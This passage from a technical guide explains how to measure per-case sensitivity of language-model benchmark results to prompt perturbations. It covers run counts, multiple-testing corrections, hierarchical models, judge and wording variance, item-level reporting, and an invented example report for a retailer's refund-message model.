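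As a control, the analyst can run a second batch of the original inputs and calculate the same measures as if the batch were perturbed. This shows how large an effect the procedure produces when the inputs haven't changed. Each variant also needs at least two runs per case to separate its effect from sampling noise.

Scoring errors can look like sensitivity. If a grader makes random mistakes on 2 percent of replies, a case the model always gets right will appear to flip in about 4 percent of pairs of runs. A wrong answer key can also make a real loss look like a gain. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the agent study by Rabanser and colleagues, warns that grading errors can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors, agents' confidence ratings predicted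 success better in almost every instance.

One of Messing's five prompt wordings for MMLU had a formatting fault. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this wording, and differences between prompts then accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance in the score. Counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised that share to 70 percent.

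NAAIMES recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. For a sensitivity analysis, the sample should include replies to both original and perturbed prompts, because a grader that marks down replies to informal questions does more harm than one that is equally strict with both. Replies that the software can't interpret need their own category, because a change from "yes" to "possibly" may matter to a doctor. Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded between 3.2 and 8.7 percent of responses because the software couldn't interpret them, often because the model hedged.

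### The cost of a verdict on each case

To find out whether one particular case has changed, the analyst needs enough runs to tell a real effect from noise. For a test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, the approximate number of runs per condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₀(1−s₀) + s₁(1−s₁)] / (s₁−s₀)²

where s₀ and s₁ are the chances of a correct answer without and with the perturbation. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. For a change of 0.2 from s₀ = 0.5, using the largest possible variance of 0.25 for both conditions gives 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.04, or about 98 runs. Two conditions and 500 cases then take about 98,000 runs.

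This is before any correction for multiple tests. If a perturbation has no effect, 500 tests at the 5 percent level will produce about 25 false positives. The strictest common correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, and the analysis then needs almost three times as many model runs.

| Change in s | Runs per condition for one case | Total for 500 cases | Total with strict correction |
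|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 392 | 392,000 | 1,120,000 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 98,000 | 280,000 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 44,000 | 124,000 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 16,000 | 45,000 |

Cases far from 0.5 need fewer runs because they vary less from run to run. A fall from 0.95 to 0.75 takes about 46 runs per condition instead of 98.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used for its main tests, is a milder correction. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It suits a search for fragile cases if someone will recheck the flagged ones anyway.

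The analyst can also save runs by working in two stages. The first stage runs all 500 cases ten times per condition, which takes 10,000 runs. The second stage tests only the 50 cases with the largest measured losses. With the strict correction for 50 tests, each of these cases needs about 213 runs per condition, which adds 21,300 runs. The total is 31,300 runs instead of 280,000.

The two-stage design makes this saving but misses some affected cases. Suppose nearly all the cases are unaffected and have s = 0.5, the noisiest situation. A case whose chance falls from 0.5 to 0 will reach the second stage about nine times in ten, but one whose chance falls from 0.5 to 0.3 will reach it only about a third of the time. Two stages therefore work well for finding large losses but poorly for finding moderate ones.

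The second stage must use fresh runs, because the first-stage results of the selected cases exaggerate their losses. Tail measures also need many cases. In the gibberish experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the worst tenth contained 50 questions for MMLU-Pro but only 19 for GPQA Diamond. For gpt-4.1, the 95 percent confidence interval for the split-sample loss ran from 14 to 34 points on MMLU-Pro and from 15 to 41 on GPQA Diamond. Zhang and colleagues calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling the questions, keeping all the runs of each question together.

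Long perturbations add to the compute needed. If each perturbation is 10,000 tokens long, 20 perturbed runs of 500 questions take 100 million input tokens per model. Zhang and colleagues list more efficient measurement of the tail as future work.

### Estimating the spread of effects

Estimating how much the effects vary across cases takes far fewer runs than reaching a conclusion about each case. The errors in the individual estimates are large, but their average size is predictable, so the analyst can subtract it from the measured variance as described earlier.

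Suppose s is 0.5 on each of 500 questions, and a perturbation raises it by 0.2 on half of them and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half. With five runs per condition, the error in a single measured effect is typically 0.30, which is larger than the effect. But the estimated standard deviation of the real effects would usually fall between about 0.15 and 0.24, close to the true value of 0.2. This takes 5,000 runs, about a twentieth of the 98,000 needed to test each question individually. The analyst would know that the perturbation has substantial effects in both directions, but would have little idea which questions it helps or hurts.

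The estimate is less precise if a few cases account for most of the change, because it then depends on how many of those cases the sample happens to include. Adding more cases improves the precision, but rerunning the same cases doesn't solve this problem.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model, also called a mixed model, uses the spread across all cases to improve the estimate for each one. For right-or-wrong answers, it usually works with the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps every estimated chance between 0 and 1:

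log[sᵢⱼ / (1 − sᵢⱼ)] = μ + cᵢ + pⱼ + (cp)ᵢⱼ

As in the analysis of variance described earlier, cᵢ is the effect of case i, pⱼ is the effect of condition j, and (cp)ᵢⱼ is their interaction. The model treats the case effects and the interactions as random draws from distributions whose spreads it estimates from all the data together.

The interaction between case and perturbation is easy to leave out. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* gives each prompt its own starting level, so that repeated runs of one prompt don't count as independent evidence. This works for estimating average effects, but a model with only a starting level for each prompt assumes that a perturbation shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every case, which is what a per-case analysis is supposed to test.

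NIST applied such models to results from a group of language models on two sets of reasoning problems. The average score was about 83 percent on both. Compared with the questions about logical fallacies, the questions about simple data tables had more consistent results on each question and larger differences between questions.

In its simplest form, a hierarchical model pulls each measured effect towards the mean:

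estimate = mean effect + w × (measured effect − mean effect)

w = (variance of real effects) / (variance of real effects + variance of the error)

For example, suppose the mean effect is zero, the real effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, and s is near 0.5. The table shows the model's estimates for a case with a measured loss of 0.40.

| Runs per condition | w | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
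| 5 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| 20 | 0.29 | −0.11 |
| 100 | 0.67 | −0.27 |

If real losses have a standard deviation of 0.1, a real loss of 0.40 is rare. A loss of 0.40 measured over 20 runs is therefore more likely to be a smaller real loss exaggerated by chance. Over 100 runs, chance is a less plausible explanation, so the estimate stays closer to the measured loss.

This correction assumes that the real effects follow a bell curve. In the gibberish experiment, a small share of the questions accounted for most of the measured change, which suggests that most real effects are close to zero and a few are very large. A bell-curve model would pull the estimates for those few cases too far towards the mean, making the most fragile cases look safer than they are. Using a distribution that allows occasional large effects reduces this problem, and new runs of the suspicious cases can check the estimates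 directly.

### Errors that more cases do not remove

The calculations so far take the judge and the wording of the instructions as given. Messing argues that most published margins of error are too small because they do the same. Testing more items averages out differences between items, but if every item shares one judge and one prompt template, it doesn't reduce the error from choosing that judge and template.

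Suppose an evaluator uses one judge and one wording, and scores have a standard deviation of 40 points across items, 3 points across equally suitable judges and 2 points across equally suitable wordings.

| Items | Standard error from items alone | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

With 10,000 items, the evaluator would report an error of 0.4 points, but the real error would be nine times as large. More data make the interval narrower but do not move its centre closer to the average over all suitable judges and wordings.

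Messing observed this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of model answers. Model judges scored the same pairs. With 100 pairs, 95 percent intervals from a single judge and wording contained the average over three judges and five wordings reasonably often, but with 2,000 pairs they did so only 78 percent of the time. Rerunning the same setup doesn't solve the problem either. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, the published intervals include only variation between reruns, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

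The remedy is to vary whatever contributes most to the variance. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, and the interaction between item and judge added 16.7 percent. Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it only slightly further, at 120 times the cost.

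These shares don't carry over between tasks. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 percent of the error, and the models shared much of the rest. Adding more models can't average out a mistake they all make. Messing recommends a small pilot to see which factors matter before spending the main budget.

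The best allocation also depends on whether the analyst wants an average or results for single cases. On MMLU, an evaluation that ran every prompt three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one that used the same budget for more questions and wordings. The repeats were mostly wasted for estimating average accuracy, but they are essential in a per-case analysis because only repeated runs show how often the model answers a given question correctly.

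A per-case effect is the difference between a judge's scores for the replies to the original and perturbed prompts, so if the judge is equally strict with both, most of that strictness cancels out. But the judge's reaction to anything the perturbation changes in the reply, such as a more casual tone, remains in the difference. Having a second judge score some of the replies in both conditions would reveal that reaction.

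### What each measure leaves out

No single number describes both the average and the individual effects. The table compares the main options.

| Measure | What it describes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | The change in accuracy | Gains and losses that cancel |
| Answers gained and lost | How many results changed in each direction | How many would also have changed in a rerun |
| Mean absolute change | The average size of the per-case effects | Their direction, and whether many cases changed slightly or a few changed greatly |
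| Worst-tail degradation | The average loss in the worst-affected cases | Gains, and how much harm each loss does |
| All-variants accuracy | The share of cases right under every variant | The difference between one failure and many |
| Within-case spread | How much a case's chance of a correct answer varies between variants | Whether the variants are worse than the original, and whether a steady answer is right |

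Within-case spread complements the mean absolute change, because it also detects variants whose effects on the same case cancel.

An analyst can measure whether answers change even without correct labels. Errica, Sanvito and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two measures for classification tasks. Sensitivity describes how much the model's predictions change across rewordings of the prompt. It doesn't require labels, but it also doesn't show whether a changed answer got better or worse. Consistency describes how predictions vary across rewordings for items of the same class, so it requires labels.

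All-variants accuracy depends heavily on the number of variants, because each one is another chance for the result to change. The same is true of its counterpart, the share of cases in which any variant changes the answer. An appendix to the chest X-ray study shows this for MedGemma-4B. The last column gives the expected rate if each paraphrase independently had a 4.8 percent chance (the observed average) of changing the answer.

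| Paraphrases per question | Questions | At least one changed answer | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,247 | 12.4% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 2,018 | 15.1% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 1,733 | 18.2% | 21.8% |

The rate for single paraphrases stayed about the same regardless of how many paraphrases a question had, so the increase doesn't mean the model was less stable on questions with five. The observed rates are below the expected ones because changes tend to fall on the same questions. The rows also contain different questions, which may account for part of the pattern.

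Researchers should therefore not directly compare "any change" rates from studies with different numbers of variants. They can instead report the rate per variant, or draw the same number of variants at random for every case. The "any change" rate is still useful when the expected number of wordings is known, such as when five doctors at a hospital will each phrase the question differently.

### Publishing the results

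If researchers publish the result of every run, readers can calculate measures that the summary leaves out. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a benchmark score alone to an exam average without the answers to the individual questions. With item-level data, others can look for faulty questions, such as ones that high-scoring models get wrong more often than low-scoring models. Jiang and colleagues have started OpenEval, a public repository for such data.

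A simple format is a table with one row per run and columns for the case, the condition and the score. The open-source program in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) accepts such tables and widens its confidence intervals when a user makes several comparisons. A sensitivity analysis should also include columns for the variant, the time of the run, the exact model version and the judge.

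Patient records are private, and NAAIMES notes that keeping test questions or answers private reduces the risk that developers train models on them. Researchers who withhold the text for these reasons can still publish case numbers and scores. Readers could then check the calculations and the distribution of effects, but not whether the perturbations preserved the meaning.

Official guidance covers parts of this procedure, and the American documents are voluntary. NIST's January 2026 draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. In it, NIST asks evaluators to consider publishing item-level results along with totals. In their comment, the Princeton researchers asked NIST to also recommend reporting how much results vary between runs of each task, how they change under perturbations, and how bad the worst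 outcomes are. They also want evaluators to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, whereas the draft presented the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

The NAAIMES guide also explains how to choose the number of items and runs on a limited budget, but it does not cover agents or how to interpret results. In August 2026, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework that organisations can adapt to their own applications to assess the real-world effects of AI systems.

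### A model report

The data in this example are invented. A retailer wants to know whether a model can answer 400 recurring messages about refunds without human review.

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule, set in advance | End the review if accuracy falls by less than 3 points and no more than five messages lose over 40 points |
| Model | Model X, version of 2 November, temperature 1, reasoning off, as in planned use |
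| Cases | The 400 most frequent refund messages of the past year |
| Perturbations | Ten variants per message: five with typos at the rate found in real messages, five paraphrases |
| Meaning check | Two employees who had not seen the results compared 200 variants with the originals; two had changed the meaning |
| Runs | 20 original and 20 perturbed per message, in random order; 16,000 in total |
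| Scoring | A model judge, which agreed with employees on 294 of 300 replies and did equally well in both conditions |

The first round gave these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.0% without perturbations, 89.2% with them |
| Mean effect | −0.8 points (95% interval −2.0 to +0.4) |
| Mean absolute change | 6.3 points measured, 2.3 expected from noise, 4.0 after subtraction |
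| Average gain and loss over all messages | 1.6 and 2.4 points |
| Loss on the worst-affected 10 percent | 21 points, with separate runs for selecting and measuring |

The retailer then reran the 40 messages with the largest measured losses 210 times per condition, which took another 16,800 runs. Testing all 400 messages equally thoroughly would have taken about 219,000 runs. After correction for 40 tests, 22 messages showed a significant loss, and nine of them lost more than 40 points. The table shows two of the 40.

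| Message | First round, 20 runs per condition | Follow-up, 210 runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Return after 31 days | 0.95 → 0.30 | 0.93 → 0.36 |
| Item damaged on arrival | 0.90 → 0.55 | 0.86 → 0.81 |

The loss on the first message was real, but most of the apparent loss on the second was due to chance. The model met the accuracy condition but failed the condition on individual messages, so the retailer keeps the human review. The results apply to this model version and these kinds of variants. The follow-up covered only the 40 messages that looked worst, so it may have missed moderate losses among the other 360.
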